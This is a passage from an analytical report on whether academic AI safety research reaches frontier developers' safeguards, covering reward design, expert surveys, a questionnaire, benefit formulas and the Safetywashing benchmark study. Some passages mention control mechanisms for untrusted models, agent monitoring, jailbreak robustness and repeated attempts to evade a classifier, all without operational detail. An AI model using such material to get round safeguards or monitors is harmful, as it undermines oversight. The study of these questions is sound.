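The closest published example comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that the company used for GPT-5. They state its aim as a constrained problem: the model should be as helpful as possible within the limits of the safety policy. But the reward for an answer is simply

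r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. The formula has no cap d and no multiplier λ.

The two methods behave differently. Under OpenAI's formula, an answer that clearly breaks the policy gets zero reward, however helpful it is, and harmless answers elsewhere cannot offset it. The formula still allows trade-offs between safety and helpfulness in borderline cases. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a perfectly safe answer that is half as helpful gets 0.5.

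Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI cite Safe RLHF as earlier work on balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, so they knew of the academic method and published a different one. Safe RLHF may have helped them think about the problem, but a citation in a list of related work does not show that it did.

A limited search found no public report of a frontier developer using the Lagrangian method to train a released model. This is weak evidence that none does, because developers keep many training details private and might not think a multiplier worth mentioning. If a given developer has a 30% chance of using the method, and developers that use it disclose this 20% of the time, finding no disclosure lowers the chance only to 26%. With a disclosure rate of 80%, the chance would fall to 8%.

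Developers may also use an equivalent method under another name. For example, an engineer might give safety a weight in the reward, measure how often the model misbehaves, and raise the weight if the rate is too high. That is adjusting λ by hand, but if an interviewer asked about constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer might say the company doesn't use it. Even if the practice is mathematically the same, it counts as transfer only if the engineer got the idea from the research.

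### Training on human preferences

Reward learning has a much clearer record of adoption. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER, which is on Leech's list. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour.

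The reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Dai and colleagues give it in the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where R is the model's score for an answer and σ converts any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

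In 2022, OpenAI used preference training to teach models to follow instructions, and the method soon became standard. By 2025, Yuan and colleagues could describe typical safety training as learning from worked examples, then from preferences. Some developers now use AI judgements in place of many human ones. Preference training has changed frontier safety practice, whatever its net effect on catastrophic risk.

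Universities' share of the credit for this success is less clear. TAMER came first, but it used direct feedback instead of comparisons, and its earlier date doesn't prove that the 2017 team needed it. Company researchers played a large part in the 2017 work and took the decisive step in 2022. The answer also depends on whether credit goes to the earliest source, which would favour the statisticians of 1952, or to the last step, which would leave universities with none. The history is good evidence that reward learning transferred, but weaker evidence that developers depended on academics for it.

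### Where the field ends

Safe reinforcement learning can look like a failure or a triumph, depending on whether preference training counts as part of it. Including it is reasonable because preference training uses reinforcement learning to make a system behave acceptably, and *Safe RLHF* belongs to both traditions. But most preference training has no explicit safety constraint, and CSET treats reward learning as a separate area in its map of research, so excluding it is also reasonable.

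The numbers below are invented to show how much the boundary matters.

| Field | Papers | Papers used by developers | Forward transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning only | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward learning only | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Both | 4,000 | 30 | 0.75% |

All three rows describe the same history, so a critic could accurately report the first and a supporter the last. To prevent this, the analyst should set the boundary before looking at what developers adopted, for example by choosing keywords or conference topics in advance. Even then, a combined rate can mislead a funder whose next grant will pay for work on constraints, because the 0.75% comes entirely from a different kind of research.

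For robustness, the conclusion depends more on what counts as a contribution. Suppose a hypothetical field produced 10,000 papers, of which 5 supplied a defence that developers use, 20 shaped how developers test defences, and 15 led them to abandon a defence that would have failed. The forward transfer rate is 0.05% if only the defences count. Including the papers on testing raises it to 0.25%, and including those that led developers to abandon a defence raises it to 0.4%, eight times the original figure. Carlini's assessment is about progress on the problem itself, so it is compatible with any of the three rates.

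A reasonable rule is to count a negative result, such as a failed defence, as a useful warning only if a developer would have made a different decision without it. If every failed defence counted, no field could ever have a low transfer rate. Developers may have learned from the first few dozen failures not to trust a simple fix, but they probably learned nothing from the thousandth.

That rule also helps divide the credit. When one paper breaks ten published defences, the developer learns from that paper, since the papers proposing those defences reported that they worked. Citation records can't show which decisions changed, and published safeguards show only what developers chose to build, so an investigator would have to ask the developers' engineers which defences they had considered and rejected, and why.

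## Asking experts

Outsiders cannot see which research a developer's engineers used or rejected, but they can ask people who know the field. Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn specialists' judgements into numbers. Risk analysts use it in industries such as nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to provide reliable statistics. An elicitation on AI safety could ask researchers how much each research area matters, or ask company staff which papers they have used. The most detailed survey of research areas took the first approach.

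### A survey of 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues wanted to tell funders which technical research would reduce AI risks most. They divided the subject into 20 categories and 105 areas, then invited 515 researchers, starting with those whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people (about 10%) responded. They made 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

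Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and there were two statements to rate:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
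- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a promise score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two ratings or fewer on either statement and ranked the other 76.

Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first (21.25), followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related abilities (20.19), and monitoring of AI agents (19.70). The table shows selected areas closer to the fields in this report, with the number of ratings in brackets.

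| Category | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Interpretability | Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Interpretability | Explainability | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 | 40 |
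| Interpretability | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| Robustness | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Robustness | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 | 51 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 | 65 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate (models criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges) | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
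| Scalable oversight | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 | 69 |

Ratings differ more within interpretability than between interpretability, robustness and scalable oversight. These three categories average 13.5, 13.4 and 11.8 across all their ranked areas, a spread of 1.7 points, while the highest and lowest areas within interpretability are 6.6 points apart. Some other categories have averages that are much further apart. Tests for specific dangers average 19.8, for example, and theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds averages 6.6.

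Whether to fund interpretability is too broad a question, because the survey's respondents favored some kinds of it over others. They liked work that checks whether interpretability methods are reliable and puts them to use. They were less keen on feature and circuit analysis, which identifies the parts of a model's internal computation and how they connect. The category labels can also mislead. The survey counts control mechanisms as robustness, but its description of them includes linear probes, which are an interpretability method. A funder who cut interpretability and kept robustness would therefore still be paying for some interpretability.

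### The areas nobody rated

Safe reinforcement learning has no score. It was one of four areas in the survey's category for systems other than language models, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped all four because each had two or fewer ratings on at least one statement. Adversarial robustness in vision systems, which covers the cat and guacamole problem, was another of the four.

The ranking leaves out the five ethics areas for the same reason. One of them, "mitigating harmful outputs", closely matches the safeguards developers describe in public. It covered filtering, red-teaming and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its example papers included *Safe RLHF*.

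O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 more people in February 2025 to fill gaps in the early responses, but many areas still had too few ratings. Perhaps few specialists in those areas received an invitation, or few of them replied. The absence of an area such as safe reinforcement learning from the ranking therefore reflects missing data and doesn't show that experts thought the area was useless.

### How little the averages can bear

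For feature and circuit analysis, seven people rated importance, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. The standard error of the mean is √(2.95/7), or about 0.65. With so few ratings, a 95% interval extends about 2.45 standard errors either way:

3.43 ± 2.45 × 0.65 = 1.8 to 5.0.

The scale runs only from 1 to 5, so the true average among experts could be almost anything from "disagree" to "strongly agree". The interval also assumes the seven people were a random sample, which they were not.

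The seven respondents disagreed sharply, even though their average rating was close to "neutral". Only two sets of seven whole-number ratings have this mean and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, most respondents thought the work was important, the rest thought it was not, and nobody chose the neutral answer.

Opinions were much closer together on the importance of validating and applying interpretability methods. The eight ratings had a variance of 0.55, which gives an interval of about 3.8 to 5.0. This still overlaps with the interval for feature and circuit analysis. Many of the same people probably rated both areas, so comparing each person's two answers would be a better test, but that requires more than the averages and variances.

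The top of the ranking is just as fragile. Forecasting new abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.42, and it would have dropped from first to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

Even with thousands of respondents, the scores couldn't be used as one of Leech's relevance inputs, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that 80% of an area's papers bear on severe harm. The scale also doesn't measure how much an area matters. Somebody who believed that one area would prevent a hundred times as much harm as another could still strongly agree that both would significantly reduce risk, and so give both a 5. The highest promise score in the survey is only 4.6 times the lowest, whereas the Center for AI Safety's relevance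 weights for adversarial robustness and power aversion differ by a factor of 100.

### Why the ratings may be too high or too low

Researchers have reasons to rate their own areas highly, since they chose the topic, know its successes, and could gain funding from a good score. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had published in each area and asked them to rate only what they knew, so many were probably judging their own work. The responses were anonymous, so nobody could check whether they were. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate familiar areas would spread the bias evenly. If it did, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would be unaffected. If specialists in some areas are more biased than those in others, the ranking would be wrong as well.

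Researchers don't always overrate their own field. The three people who rated research on double descent, a puzzle in deep learning theory, gave it an average importance of only 2. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that people who work on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. A future survey could measure the bias by asking respondents which areas they publish in. If people who publish in an area rated it 4.5 and specialists in neighbouring areas rated it 3.5, the estimated bias would be one point, though the neighbours might rate it too low because they compete for the same grants.

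The people who chose to answer are another source of error, and its direction is unknown. Suppose 10% of the experts on an area reply and give it an average importance of 4. The average among all its experts would be

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × m,

where m is the average that the other 90% would have given. Depending on m, the result could be anywhere between 1.3 and 4.9. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Paying people to take part might, and O'Brien and colleagues are considering it.

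Opinions also depend on which community the organisers invite. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one technical area a 4 or more for both importance and tractability. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical safety research. It came tenth out of 14 fields, well behind advocacy and policy. One commenter thought the people invited to the summit represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Someone can believe that technical research works and still think the next dollar should go to a more neglected field, so the two results are compatible.

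*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure or a widely discussed risk. This would favour topics such as deception over older ones, such as small changes to images, in the ratings. But a low rating for an old topic may also reflect what people have learned from years of slow progress. Repeating the survey every year would help distinguish a passing fashion from a lasting change of opinion. O'Brien and colleagues noted that new challenges had appeared by the time they published, including models trained to reason at length before they answer.

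The limit of two years and $10 million counts against slow or expensive research. Eliciting latent knowledge was rated higher than explainability on importance but lower on tractability, so the two had nearly the same promise. Access control for model weights had an importance of 4.75, one of the highest in the survey, but ranked 44th because its tractability was only 2.75. A respondent who expected research to take many years to reach practice, as it often did in Project Hindsight, could reasonably give it a low tractability score even if it was likely to be useful eventually. The requirement for "measurable" progress also favors research on tests and benchmarks, which is designed to produce measurements.

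Finally, the threshold for severe harm is far below what many people would call a catastrophe. Better fraud detection could prevent $10 billion in losses without making a pandemic or a loss of control over AI any less likely. The importance ratings therefore probably overstate how many areas affect catastrophic risk. They could also understate the relative value of areas that matter only for the worst outcomes.

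### What would help and what has already helped

Respondents rated what would reduce risk in future, and the survey's importance statement included the assumption that somebody would implement the solutions. They did not have to consider how likely a typical paper was to solve the area's core problems, or whether a frontier developer would read the research, find it practical and pay for it. The ratings therefore don't measure the forward transfer rate.

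The survey scores are also a poor guide to past transfer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback came 69th out of 76, yet some developers already use AI judgements in place of many human ones. The respondents may have thought the method did little for safety, or that companies had enough reason to develop it without another $10 million. If they thought companies would develop it anyway, the low score would be a sign of successful transfer.

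Conversely, an area that has produced little so far can score highly if experts think it is about to make progress, even before developers have used any of its results. A funder choosing the next grant should care about such promise, but someone estimating what fraction of past research has mattered needs to ask a different question.

### Repeated rounds with feedback

Experts in a survey sometimes disagree because they misread the question or don't know what others know. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, is designed to remove such disagreement. Experts answer separately and explain their reasons, then see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to sway the group.

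*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of the previous answers and the written comments explaining them.

The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. The researchers originally planned a financial threshold of $10 billion but raised it after testers pointed out that some existing harms exceeded that. O'Brien and colleagues used $10 billion as their threshold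 for severe harm.

Participants gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments continued their existing practices and added no new measures specific to AI. In the second, they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
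| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With existing practices, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Participants considered users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

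These numbers are high, and may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The feedback rounds would not remove a bias that most of the panel shared.

The study also provides little evidence about research. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. They left "pragmatic efforts" vague, so one participant may have imagined better classifiers and another a new law. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore can't be credited to technical safeguards, let alone to the papers behind them. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, too few to show what such companies use.

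A Delphi study of research areas could still improve on a single survey. For example, the seven people who split over feature and circuit analysis could explain their ratings in a second round. Those who gave it a 1 or 2 might say that the methods had worked only on small models. The others might reply with an example from a large model, or admit that they had been rating interpretability in general. Any split that remained would be more likely to reflect a real disagreement about the evidence.

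Feedback can also catch plain mistakes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that one expert, asked how much AI would raise a risk factor, gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for every test task, although a model that can solve harder tasks should be more helpful to an attacker. The project behind *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has superforecasters question experts about their reasons during the discussion, which should expose such errors.

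Agreement after several rounds does not prove accuracy. Some people move towards the majority because it is the majority. Others drop out, as 58 of the 272 did before completing all three rounds of the 2026 study. If the dissenters are the ones who leave, the panel will seem to converge without anybody changing their mind. The *Singapore Consensus* also went through several rounds of feedback, but it lists priorities without numerical ratings, so nobody can calculate a relevance share from it.

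### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

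These three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them. The method measures the mismatch between these expected shares, p, and the expert's actual shares, s:

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where N is the number of test questions and the sum covers the four ranges. The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as D through bad luck. The information score I is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and experts with very low calibration usually get no weight at all.

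Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. For expert A, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four ranges, exactly as expected, so C is 1. Expert B is overconfident and gets 4, 6, 6 and 4, which puts eight answers in the first and last ranges when a calibrated expert would expect two. That makes D about 12.4 and C about 0.006. Even if B's information score is twice A's because B gave narrower ranges, A receives about 99% of the weight.

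*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. However, the comparison scored the weights with the same formula and test questions used to set them. A fairer trial would set the weights with some of the questions and score them on the rest.

Good test questions are easier to find in some fields than in others. For example, *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) asked experts how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the previous year. Experts who follow attacks closely should answer more accurately than those who don't, and the organiser can look up the correct answer.

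No equivalent exists for research on catastrophic risk. There is no list of catastrophes that interpretability has prevented. An organiser could ask how many papers on jailbreaks a conference accepted, but a good answer would show only that the expert follows the conference, not that they can judge which research reduces risk.

Questions about adoption are more promising because their answers exist, although companies hold most of them. Experts could estimate how many of the outside methods that a developer's monitoring team tested last year went into use, and the developer could then reveal the number. Organisers could also ask about the near future, such as how many system cards from three named developers will describe an activation probe in the next 12 months. They would need perhaps 20 questions of this kind and would have to wait a year for the answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation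 for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested panels of language models instead of people and found that a small set of test questions was useful, but that a larger set gave steadier weights.

Experts who pass such a test would be better at judging which methods developers will adopt, but they might be no better at judging whether those methods make a catastrophe less likely.

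### A questionnaire for company safety staff

Whether mainstream research contributed to an existing safeguard is a factual question, and the people who built the safeguard are the most likely to know the answer. A useful questionnaire would cover one named safeguard, such as the classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons. Engineers would have to name a paper and say what it changed, which is harder than agreeing that "interpretability has been valuable".

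| Question | Form of answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which parts of this safeguard did your team have to choose or design? | A list | Technical ingredients |
| 2. Where did you first come across the idea behind each part? Please answer before checking any references. | Paper, blog post, colleague, previous job, own idea, or don't know | The route of transfer |
| 3. Did research from outside the company change what you built? If so, which paper, and what would you have built otherwise? | A title and two sentences | Backward dependence |
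| 4. Without that paper, how likely is it that you would have made the same choice within 6, 12 and 24 months? | Three percentages | Counterfactual credit |
| 5. Which other defences did you consider and reject, and did any paper persuade you to reject them? | Names and reasons | The value of negative results |
| 6. For each of these 20 papers, have you not seen it, read it, tested its method, or changed a safeguard because of it? | One choice per paper | Forward transfer rate |

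Suppose an engineer answers question 3 by saying that the team had planned to have a second language model read every prompt, but tried a probe instead because of a university paper on probes. For question 4, the engineer puts the chance that the team would have used a probe without the paper at 20% within 6 months, 50% within 12 and 80% within 24. If those chances rise steadily between the dates, the paper brought the probe forward by an average of 13.5 months, counting only the first two years. The full figure would be somewhat higher, because there is a 20% chance that the team would still not have used a probe after two years.

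Such answers are guesses about what would have happened without the research. People tend to find a good idea obvious once they know it, so the engineer may think the team would have come up with the probe sooner than it would have. This would make the research look less valuable than it was. Records from the time, such as a design document that mentions the original plan, would help check the engineer's answer.

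Question 6 covers research that led nowhere as well as research that succeeded. An investigator could draw 300 papers at random from the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference count and give 20 to each of 30 people, so that two people see each paper. If they reported that three of the 300 changed a safeguard, the estimated forward transfer rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. That equals about 23 papers in the whole collection, with a plausible range of 5 to 67.

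This estimate would probably be too low. The two people who see a paper may not know that a colleague used it, and an engineer who took an idea from a blog post may not recognise the paper behind it. The investigator could reduce the second problem by following up the sources named in question 2. Some people may also overstate what they have read or used. Adding two invented titles to each list would show how common this is.

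The investigator should choose respondents from a full list of the people who worked on the safeguard, because managers asked to choose might pick those with the most flattering story. At least two people should answer separately about each safeguard, because a former doctoral student may remember their own paper as decisive while a colleague remembers it as one of several. The respondents could then read each other's answers and revise their own, as in a Delphi study.

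Getting developers' permission may be the hardest part, because they have good reasons to keep the details of their defences from attackers and competitors. The questionnaire could begin with safeguards that system cards already describe. An outside body could collect the answers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals, such as the number of ingredients that depended on university research. Former employees could fill some of the gaps, but they may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say, and they may not know what the company has changed since they left.

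## From adoption to lower risk

Even perfect answers to such a questionnaire would only show which research changed a safeguard. The chance of a catastrophe might be the same as before if a developer used the method only against a minor harm, attackers got around it, or staff didn't run it where the danger is.

Test results can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once. The developer may ban the account long before then, but the 90% figure doesn't show whether that will happen.

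A safeguard can change what a company decides to release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a company would otherwise have held its model back, the safeguard's effect should be measured by comparing the public release of a guarded model with no release. The safeguard could then increase the risk even if it works as designed.

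Competition may also keep a known safeguard out of use. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe development and faster, riskier development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rivalry between states. Under some conditions in the model, the state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Research that helped it catch up could therefore increase the risk, even if it also made the technology somewhat safer.

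### A formula for the benefit

A rough formula combines these effects:

B = s × e × c × k − h

Here B is the benefit of the research, as a share of all catastrophic risk over some period, and

- s is the share of that risk that the safeguard addresses;
- e is the safeguard's effectiveness, or the fraction of the addressed risk that it removes, given the other safeguards already in place;
- c is the share of the credit for the safeguard that belongs to the research;
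- k is the counterfactual part, or the fraction of the effect that would have been missing without the research;
- h is the harm from faster capabilities, also as a share of total risk.

The inputs c and k are easy to confuse. If a safeguard needs two papers, removing either one removes the whole effect, so k could be 100% for both. An analyst adding up the value of many papers therefore needs c to avoid counting the same effect twice. But a funder deciding whether to pay for just one of the two papers can set c to 1 if the other is certain to exist.

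Suppose a field's research contributed to a monitor for requests about biological weapons. With the invented inputs s = 20%, e = 30%, c = 30%, k = 10% and h = 0.05%,

B = (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1) − 0.0005 = 0.0018 − 0.0005 = 0.13%.

If the total risk over the period were 5%, the research would have reduced it by 0.0065 percentage points, or about 1 in 15,000. The next table changes one input at a time, again using invented ranges.

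| Input | Range | Benefit at the low end | Benefit at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk addressed (s) | 5% to 40% | −0.005% | 0.31% |
| Effectiveness (e) | 10% to 60% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| Credit (c) | 20% to 40% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Counterfactual part (k) | 2% to 50% | −0.014% | 0.85% |
| Harm from faster capabilities (h) | 0% to 0.5% | 0.18% | −0.32% |

The counterfactual part has the largest effect on the size of the benefit because it has by far the widest range. The harm term can do the most to make the research harmful on balance. How to divide credit among universities, non-profits and companies matters least, although it is the easiest of the five inputs to study from published papers.

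### If the company would have found the method anyway

In his work on prioritising research, Owen Cotton-Barratt compares what would happen with and without extra investment in a problem. If a university paper leads a developer to deploy a monitor in January 2027, and the developer's own staff would otherwise have found the method in January 2028, the paper adds one year of protection. The value of that year depends on the length of the dangerous period, when AI systems could cause a catastrophe and the world has no adequate defence.

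If the dangerous period starts in January 2027 and the risk is the same in every year, the counterfactual part is 10% for a ten-year period, 50% for a two-year period and 100% for a period of a year or less. If the period starts in 2029, the counterfactual part is zero, because the company would have had the monitor by then anyway. When the risk is uneven, the counterfactual part is the share of the risk that falls within the year gained. For example, if defences are weakest at the start and 60% of a ten-year period's risk therefore falls in 2027, the counterfactual part is 60%.

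Nobody knows how soon a company would have found a given method, but studies of simultaneous discovery give some idea. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every result in one database, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

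Clancy treats 2% to 3% as the yearly chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea, and calculates a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, and Clancy suggests that their yearly chance could be 10%. At that rate, the chance that nobody will have published the idea after 20 years falls to 12%.

These rates can replace the fixed delay of one year. If somebody else has a chance q of finding the method in each year, and an evenly dangerous period of T years begins when the paper appears, then

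k = [1 − (1 − q)^T] / [−T × ln(1 − q)].

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | k for a 2-year period | k for a 5-year period | k for a 10-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% | 28% | 14% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for safeguards. Companies with large research teams are looking for the same methods, and the methods that look useful enough for developers to adopt are also the ones other people are most likely to pursue. The near-simultaneous work on sparse autoencoders is one example. If the danger begins five years after the paper, k for a five-year period falls from 28% to less than 1% when the yearly chance of rediscovery is 50%, but only from 94% to 83% when the chance is 2.5%.

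*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) argues from citation records that breakthroughs are usually made more than once, independently. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, so that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries. But two papers can displace the same earlier work without containing the same idea, so this measure probably gives a higher rate of duplication than the studies Clancy reviews. Li and colleagues still think funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen, and timing is what matters most during a short dangerous period.

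Clancy thinks ideas are most at risk of being lost when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. This is a point in favour of mainstream research with other aims. Nobody working on misuse was competing with Alain and Bengio to develop linear probes, although engineers might have tried the same simple method later.

### Safety scores that measure capability

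Some safety properties improve whenever developers train a more capable model. Research on such a property has a small counterfactual part, because much of the improvement would have come without it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested which safety benchmarks measure properties of this kind. The title is their word for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Their method had four steps:

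1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best separated the models. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between them.
3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
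4. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety score, as a percentage from −100% (opposite orders) to 100%.

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
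| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in scalable oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
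| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked general capability and training compute. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model. Plausible arguments about a topic were a poor way to predict which benchmarks had this problem.

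Even within one topic, the result could depend on the choice of metric. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The robustness tests gave sharply different results. The first six rows below are for language models, and the last two are for image classifiers, where ordinary accuracy replaces the capabilities score.

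| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: stronger changes to the wording | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks that add computer-optimised text (GCG) | −28.4% |
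| ImageNet-A: unaltered but difficult photos | 97.9% |
| Small changes optimised to fool the classifier | −41.8% |

More capable models did better on fixed collections of hard examples, but not on inputs that an attacker designed to make them fail. Robustness researchers' progress on the small-perturbation problem, shown in the last row, may have been slow, but this evidence suggests they were working on a problem that greater capability alone would not solve.

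*Safetywashing* cannot settle the argument about interpretability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, trojans and anomaly detection because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

### Objections and later tests

A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. A model that gives wrong medical advice is dangerous, and fixing it matters even if the next model will be more accurate. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain as models grow. Their argument is persuasive if models improve before the flaw becomes dangerous, but less so if a company deploys the flawed model in the meantime.

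A rank correlation also doesn't show how much a property improves. If five successively more capable models fail a test 50%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of the time, the correlation is 100%, yet waiting for a better model would hardly help. Ren and colleagues therefore considered a benchmark most open to misuse when its scores both correlated with capability and rose steeply with it.

The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement. Developers with the most computing power may also have the largest safety teams, in which case safety research would be responsible for some of the gains that seem to come from scale. The sample is also small, at 26 models. If we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for AdvGLUE++'s correlation runs from about 9% to 72%, so the benchmark could belong on either side of the 40% line. Models from the same company resemble each other, so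 the real uncertainty is larger.

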